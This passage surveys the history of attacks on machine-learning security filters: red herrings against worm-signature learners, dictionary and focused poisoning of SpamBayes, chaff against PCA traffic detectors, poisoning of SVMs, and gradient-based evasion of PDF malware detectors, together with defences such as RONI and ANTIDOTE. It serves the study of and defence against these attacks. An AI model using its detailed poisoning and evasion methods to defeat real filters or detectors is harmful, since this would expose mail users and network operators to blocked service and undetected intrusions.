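An attacker who wants a filter to block legitimate mail cannot rewrite that mail, but she can often influence what the filter learns about it. In the 2006 taxonomy, this is a causative availability attack. Over the next few years, researchers built such attacks against programs that learn the signatures of computer worms and against the spam filter SpamBayes. How much of the training data an attacker must control depends on the filter, but there is also a general limit on what any filter can withstand.

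### How much bad data a learner can survive

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved the limit mentioned in the previous section, that an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can stop a learner from guaranteeing an error below ε. Their attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

The proof makes two different situations look identical to the learner. Suppose that a filter has 1,050 examples of spam and 1,050 of legitimate mail, and that only two rules are plausible. They agree on everything except two messages, "cheap meeting" and "order thesis". Under one rule the first is spam and the second is legitimate, and under the other it is the reverse. Whichever of the two is really spam makes up 5% of genuine spam, and the other makes up 5% of genuine legitimate mail. The attacker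 plants 50 examples in each collection:

| Examples the filter receives | If "cheap meeting" is spam | If "order thesis" is spam |
|---|---|---|
| "cheap meeting", labelled spam | 50 genuine | 50 planted |
| "order thesis", labelled spam | 50 planted | 50 genuine |
| "cheap meeting", labelled legitimate | 50 planted | 50 genuine |
| "order thesis", labelled legitimate | 50 genuine | 50 planted |

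The other 950 examples in each collection are the same in both situations. The filter is therefore trained on the same data either way and has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misses 5% of spam and blocks 5% of legitimate mail. The attacker has planted 50 of every 1,050 examples, or 4.8%, and collecting more data doesn't help if she keeps planting that share.

Random errors do much less damage because they fall on all kinds of messages, while the attacker puts all of hers on the two messages that decide between the rules. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when each label has a fixed chance of being wrong, as long as that chance is below one half.

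A filter can reduce the damage by making some decisions at random. If it blocked each disputed message half the time, it would get 2.5% of spam and 2.5% of legitimate mail wrong under either rule, instead of risking 5%. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised rules can halve the best error that fixed rules can guarantee against this kind of attacker, but cannot reduce it further.

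These are worst-case results. A real attacker may not find two messages that are both common and hard to classify, so 4.8% of the data may not be enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a filter will survive a smaller share. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can tolerate a share of nearly ε/4 if it finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, but finding that rule may take impractically long. Practical filters use faster methods, and some fail with much less bad data.

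### Red herrings in worm signatures

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. It can spread faster than people can write signatures for it, so researchers built systems that learn signatures from captured traffic. *Polygraph* (2005), by Newsome, Karp and Song, describes one such system, whose signatures consist of several separate byte strings. Even a polymorphic worm, which disguises most of its content differently in each copy, usually has to send certain bytes to exploit the flaw it depends on.

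One version of Polygraph collects the strings that appear in every captured copy of a worm and blocks any traffic that contains all of them. A year later, in *Paragraph* (2006), the same researchers, Newsome, Karp and Song, showed that a worm author can defeat it by adding useless strings, or red herrings, to every copy. Suppose the exploit needs the string W and the worm author adds A, B and C. Polygraph's signature then requires all four strings. When the worm stops sending A, the signature no longer matches. Once Polygraph captures a new copy, it removes A from the signature, and the worm stops sending B.

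With 400 red herrings, the signature is useless until Polygraph has captured 400 copies of this kind. The extra strings don't have to make the worm longer. Newsome and colleagues took a real web server exploit that already needed 800 bytes of padding and replaced the padding with 400 two-byte strings.

To time each change, the worm has to find out when a new signature is in use. A simpler version avoids this by including each red herring in each copy with probability p. If there are α red herrings and Polygraph has captured s copies, the expected share of new copies that the signature misses is

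F = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

On average, α·pˢ of the red herrings appear in all s copies by chance, so the signature requires them. A new copy matches only if it contains all of them. With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, a signature based on 100 copies misses about 70% of the worm's traffic. The researchers' tests with the web server exploit agreed with the formula.

To estimate the effect of the delay, they modelled a worm that tries random addresses on a network with a million vulnerable computers, while Polygraph monitors 1,000 addresses. For every copy that Polygraph captures, each vulnerable computer has had roughly a one in 1,000 chance of infection. If five copies are enough for a good signature, the worm infects about 5,000 computers. With 400 red herrings, it infects 330,000. The calculation favours the defender, because it assumes that every new signature reaches the whole network at once.

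Red herrings work even though every label is correct, since all the captured copies are worms. Checking the labels more carefully would therefore not help, though it could help against Kearns and Li's attacker, who mislabels examples. Newsome and colleagues suggested running the vulnerable program on each captured copy to see which bytes cause the break-in, and ignoring the rest.

### Making ordinary traffic look worse than the worm

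Red herrings are an integrity attack because they let the worm through. Newsome and colleagues also found an attack that can make Polygraph block legitimate traffic. It targets a version based on naive Bayes, which computes a ratio for each string, comparing how often it appears in worm samples and in ordinary traffic. This version multiplies the ratios, whereas the toy filter adds their logarithms.

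In this attack, the worm's author looks for strings shared by ordinary requests of one type. Suppose ten strings always occur together, in 5% of ordinary requests, and each copy of the worm contains three of the ten, chosen at random. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of ordinary requests, a ratio of 6.

- A copy of the worm scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the strings that the exploit really needs.
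- An ordinary request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

The ordinary request therefore scores higher than the worm unless the exploit's own strings contribute a ratio of more than 6⁷, or about 280,000, which means they must occur in fewer than one in 280,000 ordinary requests. If they are more common than that, no threshold can catch the worm without also blocking 5% of legitimate traffic, however many copies Polygraph captures. Newsome and colleagues call this a correlated outlier attack.

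The attack's effect depends on how many false alarms the defender tolerates. If the threshold allows at most 1% of ordinary traffic to trigger an alarm, the worm gets through. If it allows 10%, Polygraph blocks the ordinary requests, denying service to the people who make them. Nelson and colleagues later pointed out that the group had analysed this attack without running it against a real system.

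*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) uses a more direct way to make a signature learner block legitimate traffic. Its target is Autograph, another system that learns worm signatures. As Huang and colleagues explain, Autograph first looks for computers that scan the network, as an infected computer would, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic they send. The attacker scans the network from her own computer to attract suspicion, then sends packets that resemble requests for, say, a competitor's order page. Autograph learns a rule that matches those requests and blocks the competitor's customers, so the harm comes from the defence's reaction to harmless traffic, as in an allergy.

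One remedy is to test new signatures on a collection of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this check does not solve the problem, and devised two attacks that it cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Any such collection is also always somewhat out of date. For example, traffic recorded last month contains no requests for a page that went online today.

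### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues brought attacks of this kind to spam in 2008. They chose SpamBayes because it relied entirely on machine learning and was popular, with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each token w a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

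N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data ("H" stands for ham). N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the token w. If a token appears in the same proportion of spam and legitimate messages, its score is 0.5.

Suppose that the training data consists of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and that an attacker adds 100 spam messages containing both a rare word and a common one:

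| Word | Legitimate messages | Spam before | Score before | Spam after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Common | 500 | 2 | 0.004 | 102 | 0.17 |

The rare word was perfect evidence of legitimate mail and is now strong evidence of spam. The common word is weaker evidence of legitimate mail than before, but it still counts as such because 100 messages cannot outweigh 500. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, but Huang and colleagues note that they are also less likely to appear in the messages the attacker wants to block.

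These are raw scores. SpamBayes also smooths them, pulling the score of a token towards a neutral starting value if few training messages contain it. It then takes up to 150 tokens whose smoothed scores f(w) are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

Here n is the number of tokens and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, a standard tool for combining statistical tests. H is close to 1 when the tokens indicate spam. S is the same formula with f(w) replaced by 1 − f(w), so it is close to 1 when the tokens indicate legitimate mail. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message if I is at most 0.15, blocks it if I is above 0.9, and marks it "unsure" in between.

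Without smoothing, a message that contained only the two words in the example would score almost 0 before the attack and 0.58 after it, and SpamBayes would then classify it as unsure. The attacker may not need the message to be classified as spam. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, where the user has to look for them. Others leave them in the inbox, and if every message is unsure, the filter saves no work.

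### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation filters its users' mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on everything they receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of her messages but has little control over the headers. SpamBayes always trains on her messages as spam, a realistic assumption because they are spam. She doesn't need access to the filter or mislabelled examples.

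As in the taxonomy's example, the attacker hopes the user will give up on the filter. A user who keeps it on will still see her advertisements when searching the spam folder for missing mail.

The attacker does not know which words the user's future mail will contain, so she includes as many as she can. Nelson and colleagues show that this is the best strategy, because adding a word to an attack message does not affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The ideal attack would contain every possible token, which they approximated with a dictionary of 98,568 English words and with the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussions. The two lists shared about 61,000 words, but only the Usenet list had slang and frequent misspellings.

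The experiments used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which has 92,189 messages (52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate) and is based on Enron e-mail. SpamBayes was trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker's share of the training data was varied from 0.1% to 10%. At 1%, or 101 attack messages, the Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

That is far worse than the theory requires. The 101 messages are about 2% of the spam examples. For that share, Kearns and Li's limit is an error of about 2%, and a learner that found the rule that disagreed with the fewest training examples could keep its error to about 8% if the correct rule were among those it considered. Most of the damage therefore comes from how SpamBayes learns. It scores each word separately, so a few very long messages can change the scores of tens of thousands of words.

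Barreno and colleagues later gave a more detailed breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, in which 1% is only about ten attack messages:

| Attack | Legitimate mail: accepted / unsure / blocked | Spam blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% / 2.5% / 0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% / 23% / 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% / 29% / 24% | 99% |
| Every token (ideal attack) | 4.6% / 12% / 83% | 100% |

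The last column shows that the filter, while it is on, blocks more of the spammer's advertisements than before the attack. She gains only if the user reacts as she hopes. An attacker who wants to disrupt someone's mail does not have this problem.

The attack also involves more effort than the small number of messages suggests. In the larger experiment, when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the dictionary version contained about seven times as many tokens as all the other mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought people were more likely to notice the number of messages than the number of words.

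### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to stop one particular message can send spam containing words likely to appear in it, rather than a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from reaching a customer. Before the bids arrive, the contractor sends the customer spam that contains the names of the competitors, their products and their employees. If the bids follow a common template, the contractor can guess even more of the words.

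The two attacks differ only in what the attacker knows. In general, she has an estimate of how likely each word is to appear in the next legitimate message. If she knows nothing about that message, she should include every word. If she knows its exact text, she can include only the words in it, which makes her spam much shorter and less conspicuous.

To measure the value of this knowledge, the researchers chose legitimate messages at random as targets and let the attacker guess each word correctly with a fixed probability. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. When she guessed half the words but sent only 100 messages, she changed the verdict on 32%.

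A partial guess works well because the scores of the words the attacker guesses usually rise a great deal, while the scores of the words she misses fall only slightly. Under the formula, the missed words' scores fall because the attack increases the total number of spam messages but not the number that contain those words.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues' main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message, RONI checks whether doing so would make the filter worse. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

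1. It draws several small training sets from mail that the filter already has, each with a separate quiz set of messages whose labels are known.
2. For each pair, it trains one filter without the new message and one with it, and compares their accuracy on the quiz set.
3. It does the same for a sample of ordinary messages to find out how much a single message normally changes the results.
4. It rejects the new message if the average loss of accuracy is more than three standard deviations worse than the median for the ordinary messages.

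A 90,000-word message has an obvious effect on a small training set. In the first tests in 2008, each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more of the quiz's legitimate messages on average, whereas an ordinary spam message never added more than 4.4 errors. RONI caught every dictionary message in both sets of experiments. After it removed them, SpamBayes again accepted 95% of legitimate mail and blocked 87% of spam, whichever word list the attacker had used.

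RONI is much less effective against focused attacks. The next table shows the share of target messages that SpamBayes still accepted as legitimate when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000.

| Words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A focused attack harms one future message, and the quiz sets may not contain anything like it. For example, attack messages that use the names of two competing firms do no measurable harm to a quiz of meeting notes and newsletters. RONI rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words. It rejected 25% when she guessed them all, probably because the longer list overlapped more with other people's messages, but most of the attacks still succeeded. To catch the rest, the defender would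 need quiz messages similar to the target, which requires knowing in advance what the attacker wants to block.

The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It excluded about 3% of ordinary mail from the training data. The filter then blocked more spam (87% instead of 80%) but accepted slightly less legitimate mail (95% instead of 97%). Training took about 100 times as long, though Barreno and colleagues had not tried to make it fast. They warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these would differ from anything in the training data. The quiz also needs correctly labelled mail that the attacker has not contaminated.

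As another defence, Nelson and colleagues tried adjusting the filter's two thresholds to the training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold might still separate the two. The adjusted filter never blocked legitimate mail outright, but even with 1% contamination it marked almost all spam as unsure.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

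The experiments showed that SpamBayes was vulnerable, but there is little sign that spammers exploited this. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 message to the program's mailing list, Mason wrote that the dictionary attack was very similar to the one Stern and colleagues had tested in 2004, and that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. In 2011, Huang and colleagues still wrote that the known attacks on working filters were mostly attempts to disguise spam.

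This is weak evidence because it rests on what a few specialists noticed. But a spammer also had good reasons not to try this attack. She would have to send very large messages to people whose filters would then catch more of her spam, and wait for them to lose patience. If they did switch the filter off, every other spammer would benefit without doing any of the work. Newsome and colleagues had already doubted that tailoring a correlated outlier attack to a single user would be worthwhile for a spammer.

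Simple precautions might also have stopped the cruder versions. Mason suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, an attacker would need almost 10,000 messages, instead of 100, to add each word in the English dictionary to the spam examples 100 times. In a reply, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he thought he was already doing something like RONI by intuition when he trained the filter by hand. Nelson and colleagues had left aside the possibility that users might inspect the training data and remove attack messages.

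Newsome and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet widely deployed an automatic generator of worm signatures, so worm authors had no reason to use red herrings.

The lack of reports is least reassuring for focused attacks, because the victim may never notice one. A dictionary attack works by making the user lose faith in the filter, so the user has to notice the damage. A focused attack succeeds when one message disappears and the customer assumes that the competitor never sent a bid. The attacker may need to succeed only once, and a single contract could be worth far more to her than a spammer earns from one recipient. None of these studies measured how often focused attacks happen, and counting complaints about broken filters would not reveal it. Researchers later faced a similar problem with language models, where planted training data can also affect only a few chosen inputs.

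## Attack strength becomes a measured quantity, 2009 to 2013

The 2006 taxonomy classified attacks but did not provide a way to quantify their strength. From 2009, members of the same Berkeley group and researchers in Tübingen and Cagliari began to vary an attack's strength. They limited how much traffic the attacker could add, how many examples it could plant or how many features it could alter, and measured how much more a detector missed as they raised the limit.

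### Extra traffic as a budget

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attacker planning a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms its victim with a flood of traffic. The flood has to cross the backbone of an internet provider that watches for unusual volumes. The provider can see the total traffic on each link but can't directly see each flow, the traffic between one entry point and one exit point. A flood in a single flow is hard to notice in the totals.

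The detector relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a technique that finds the directions in which data varies most. On Abilene, a research network with 12 hubs and 144 flows, four directions account for most of the variation in link traffic. The detector treats variation along those four as normal and raises an alarm if what remains is too large:

‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here x lists the volumes on all links in a five-minute interval, c is their average, P removes the part along the four normal directions, and Q is the threshold.

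The weakness is that PCA treats any large variation in its training data as normal. An attacker who controls an entry point can add irregular junk traffic, called chaff, to the flow she plans to use for a later flood. If that flow varies enough during training, the normal directions tilt towards it and the flood no longer stands out.

The attacker gets more from the same amount of chaff if she times it well. Suppose a flow alternates between 90 and 110 units, and she can add 10 units on average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

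| Chaff | Resulting volumes | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 110 | 100 |
| 10 units all the time | 100, 120 | 100 |
| 20 units half the time, at random | 90, 110, 110, 130 | 200 |
| 20 units whenever the volume is high | 90, 130 | 400 |

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random. A locally informed one watches the link she controls and adds chaff when its traffic is above average, with larger additions the further above average it is. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. The researchers considered her unrealistic but included her to find the limits of the method. She looks for the largest flood that the trained detector would miss, provided that

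Σ |Aₜ,ᵩ| ≤ B and every Aₜ,ᵩ ≥ 0

where Aₜ,ᵩ is the chaff she adds to flow q at time t and B is her budget. This is a limit on the l1 norm of her changes. The amounts cannot be negative because she can't remove other people's traffic. An approximate solution showed that even she should put all her chaff into the flow that will carry the flood.

Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When chaff raised average link traffic by 10%, it missed 28% of the locally informed attacker's floods and 38% of the globally informed attacker's. With a 30% increase, it missed more than 90% of the globally informed attacker's floods, although an increase of that size might attract attention. Even a 28% chance of evading detection may be enough, because the attacker can try again five minutes later.

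### Poisoning slowly

The provider retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything that raised an alarm. An attacker can exploit this by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Each new model is trained on the chaff that the last one missed, so it takes slightly more chaff to raise an alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a Boiling Frog attack, after the tale of a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

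When the attacker increased average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. Achieving the same miss rate in a single week would have required an increase of about 18%. At 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks, but at first it also rejected much more of the chaff. With growth of 5% or less, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week.

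These multi-week figures come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. The researchers argued that steady traffic was the easy case for the detector, so failure there was strong evidence against it. But on a real network, both the provider and the attacker would have more trouble predicting what the detector had learned.

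Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces PCA's measure of variation. PCA finds directions with a large standard deviation, which a few extreme values can change completely. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 5 becomes 500, the standard deviation rises to about 222, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

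*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the original detector and ANTIDOTE performed similarly on clean data. With 10% chaff, the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms became much worse for the original detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE.

### How far each planted point can move a detector

ANTIDOTE's resistance was shown by experiment. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, wanted proof, because security concerns what an attacker could do and not only what happens on average. They returned to Barreno and colleagues' spherical detector, which becomes increasingly hard to move because it never discards old data.

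Kloft and Laskov gave it a memory of fixed size n, so that it could keep up with innocent changes. In one version, each accepted point x moves the centre c to

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

The attacker's best choice is again the point on the sphere's edge nearest to her intrusion. It is one radius r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/n. The next point, placed on the new edge, moves the centre by another r/n.

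| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector starts with 1,000 and never forgets | Points needed with a memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

This assumes that the attacker supplies all the traffic. If she supplies only a fraction ν, ordinary traffic keeps pulling the centre back, and the pull grows stronger the further the centre has moved. When the centre is D radii from where it began, her points push it forward by ν·r/n per arrival on average, while ordinary points pull it back by (1 − ν)·D·r/n. The two cancel out at

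D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long she continues, and she would need to control half the traffic to move it by a whole radius.

There is a gap in this protection. Once the sphere has moved, some ordinary traffic may lie outside it. The detector rejects that traffic and stops learning from it, which weakens the pull back towards the original centre. Kloft and Laskov closed the gap by also capping the false positive rate at α, on the grounds that an operator would notice too many false alarms. If ordinary points all lie within one radius of their own average, the limit becomes

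D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the false alarm rate is capped at 1%, the bound is about 0.063 radii. The cap protects the detector only if somebody watches the false alarm rate and stops the learning when it gets too high. In tests on real web traffic and exploits, the bounds were close to what the attacks achieved.

Kloft and Laskov recommended the same procedure for other systems: describe the learner and the attacker, state the attacker's constraints, find her best attack and bound what she can gain from it. Their examples of constraints include the share of traffic she controls, the amount of data she can add, the false alarms she can risk causing and the norm of her changes. In 2010, a norm bound was one of several possible constraints, to be used if it suited the application.

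### One planted point against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so a single well-placed example can move it a lot.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, searched for the most damaging example to add to an SVM's training data. Their attacker chooses the example's label and calculates how small changes to its features would affect the SVM's error on separate validation data. She changes the features in the direction that increases the error fastest, then repeats the calculation. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one such example raised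 the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

The attacker in this experiment knows the learning algorithm and all of its training data, which is a strong assumption. But she does not need access to the training database, because developers often collect malware samples from public repositories and honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attacks), and anyone can send samples to either.

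### The security evaluation curve

By 2013, researchers had expressed attack strength in words, messages, units of traffic and radii. Biggio, Fumera and Roli offered a common procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2013). The designer of a classifier specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then solves an optimisation problem to find the attacker's strategy, which is the best attack available under those assumptions. Biggio and colleagues used the same procedure in 2014 for evasion and poisoning of SVMs.

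The designer then repeats the attack at increasing strengths and plots the classifier's performance at each one. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's later history of the field, calls this plot a security evaluation curve.

We can draw one using the toy filter. Four spam messages, "order cheap watches", "cheap watches", "order watches" and "order affordable", have scores of 4.0, 3.5, 2.0 and 0.8. The spammer may add up to a fixed number of good words and always uses the strongest. The table compares the original filter with a more cautious version that gives each good word half its original weight.

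| Good words allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam missed by the original filter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spam missed by the cautious filter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both filters catch all the spam when nobody is attacking, so an ordinary test on these messages would not distinguish them. The curve shows that the cautious filter gets worse more slowly as the attack gets stronger, but not how much more legitimate mail it blocks. The legitimate message "Cheap meeting regards" scores −0.2 with the original weights and gets through, but the cautious filter gives it 0.9 and blocks it. A fair comparison therefore has to set both filters to the same false positive rate.

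### Lowering the score within a fixed distance

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, applied this procedure to attackers who leave the training data alone. Lowd and Meek's attacks relied on a linear classifier, and later work had extended evasion only to some related types. The new attack could be used on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, including non-linear SVMs and neural networks. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and solves

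minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The function g is the classifier's score, which is negative for inputs it accepts, d is a distance, and d_max is the furthest she may go. She solves the problem by gradient descent:

1. She calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature.
2. She takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the step takes her beyond d_max, she moves back to the edge of the permitted region.
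4. She repeats this until the score stops falling.

An attacker who does not know the classifier can train a copy, called a surrogate, on inputs she has collected, labeled by the real classifier if possible. She then crafts an input that evades the surrogate and hopes that it also evades the original.

Gradient descent can lead her into regions where there was little or no training data. The learning algorithm had no reason to get the score right there, so it may be flat, leaving her with no direction to follow, or it may differ between the copy and the original. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate inputs:

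minimise g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum covers n legitimate examples xᵢ that the attacker has. The function k is large when x is close to an example and almost zero when x is far away, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The researchers call this term the mimicry component, after the mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. With it, the attacker usually takes a less direct route, so she may need more changes to reach the same score, but she is more likely to reach a region that the real classifier accepts.

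They first demonstrated the attack visually on what they called a toy example, a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image had 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, and the attacker's changes across all pixels could total up to 5,000, an average of about 6 per pixel. Without the mimicry component, the altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM classified it as a 7. With the component, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The attack did not have to keep the image recognizable to a person as a 3.

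### Malicious PDF files

Their main test was on PDF files, which can carry malicious code. Earlier in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov had reported in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* that one kind of classifier for detecting malicious PDFs was almost immune to evasion. Their detector classifies a file by how its objects are arranged. For example, an instruction to run a script when the file opens is typical of malicious files, while a page count is typical of harmless ones. They assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely but can only add content, since removing parts might break the attack.

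Šrndić and Laskov took the harmless file that the detector was most confident about and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious ones. Detection by a linear SVM fell to about 50%. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a file by its similarity to individual training examples, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. When they tried this SVM, its misses rose only from 28 to 30. The paper gives the success rate as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.

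They called this the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", but admitted that they had no rigorous explanation for the result. They suspected that the non-linear score was too hard for an attacker to work backwards from. Another possible, simpler explanation is that a malicious file keeps all its own features when a harmless file's features are added, so it may not be very similar to the harmless file.

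Biggio and colleagues, with Šrndić and Laskov now among the co-authors, tested non-linear classifiers again with gradient descent. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with a different set of features that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. The attacker could raise a count but not lower it:

x₀ ≤ x

Under this rule, d_max is the maximum number of keywords the attacker may add. The researchers tried values from 0 to 50 and set each classifier to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files.

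| Classifier | Without the mimicry component | With the mimicry component |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Attack almost always succeeds with 5 to 10 keywords | Attack needs more keywords |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | Attack succeeds, but needs more keywords | Attack succeeds much more often at some settings |
| Neural network | Search stops early on most files | Attack succeeds much more often |

Against the linear SVM, the attacker kept adding the keyword weighted most strongly toward "harmless" until she reached the maximum count the experiment allowed. Without the mimicry component, an attacker who had only a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files did almost as well as one who knew the target classifier.

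*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits these results with showing for the first time that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded, contrary to the earlier report. Because the experiment used different features and far fewer files than Šrndić and Laskov's, it does not refute their count of two extra misses, but it does refute the conclusion that a non-linear score is enough to stop a capable attacker. Copying one harmless file is a single guess, whereas gradient descent searches for a combination of additions that works on the particular file.

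The neural network results also show a limitation of the new method. If the researchers had tested only the version of the attack without the mimicry component, they would have concluded that the network was far more secure than the SVMs. That version did poorly because the network's score was so flat around most malicious files that the search had no slope to follow. A low curve can mean that the classifier is secure or that the attack is poor, and readers cannot tell which from the plot alone.

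### What the distance limit stood for

Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of her changes, and that the right measure depends on the application. Their example was a spammer who can alter only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning. In that case d_max is closely related to the costs in Dalvi and colleagues' model, where the spammer disguises a message only if the disguise costs less than she gains from delivery. A designer who doesn't know the gain can read the curve at every plausible d_max.

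The match is only approximate. Each change slightly reduces the payoff for Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, so she stops as soon as the message gets through. An attacker with a fixed budget can't exceed it, but she has no reason to stop early because changes within it carry no penalty.

The limit of 50 keywords in the PDF experiment also does not clearly correspond to a limit on real attackers. An attacker could probably add hundreds by inserting comments, which the victim need not notice, and the eleventh keyword is hardly more difficult to add than the tenth. The add-only rule reflects a real difficulty in altering such files, but d_max mainly provides a scale for comparing classifiers. The limit on brightness changes in the digit images serves the same purpose, since darkening a pixel takes no real effort. The amount of chaff has a clearer connection with the attacker's difficulties, because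 adding more increases the risk that the provider will notice.

Biggio and colleagues had their attacker go beyond the smallest change that works, because a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. Retraining that slightly weakened the effect of "meeting" was enough to stop the toy spammer's smallest disguise, "order affordable watches meeting thesis". If she also adds "regards", the message scores −1.1 before that retraining and −0.6 after it, so it gets through both times. The extra margin matters even more when the attacker has only a surrogate classifier, because its boundary will not exactly match the real one.

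A designer who is unsure of the attacker's budget can plot the whole curve. This loses nothing compared with finding the smallest change each message needs, at least if the attacker knows the classifier and searches perfectly. The four spam messages in the earlier example need at least 4, 4, 2 and 1 good words to pass the original filter. Counting the messages that can pass within each word budget reproduces the filter's curve exactly. The average of 2.75 words would hide the differences between messages, since one gets through with a single word and two need four.

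Biggio and colleagues chose not to compute equilibria because they thought realistic constraints were too complex for the existing game-theoretic models. With a curve, a designer can compare classifiers without knowing a particular attacker's gains or limits, but still needs that information to decide which part of the curve matters and whether any of the classifiers is secure enough. Researchers who found similar failures in deep neural networks at about the same time instead looked for the smallest change to an image that caused an error.

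## Small perturbations of images, 2013 to 2014

The search for the smallest change to an image began as an attempt to understand deep neural networks. These programs pass an image through several layers of simple units. Each unit combines outputs from the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked what the units represent and how smoothly the output changes when the image changes.

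### What the units represent

Researchers often interpreted a unit by looking at the images to which it responded most strongly. If these all showed white flowers, the unit seemed to detect white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units, and those images also seemed to share a theme. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole and that single units have no special status. This method relies on people's judgement of what a group of images has in common. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group, objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections.

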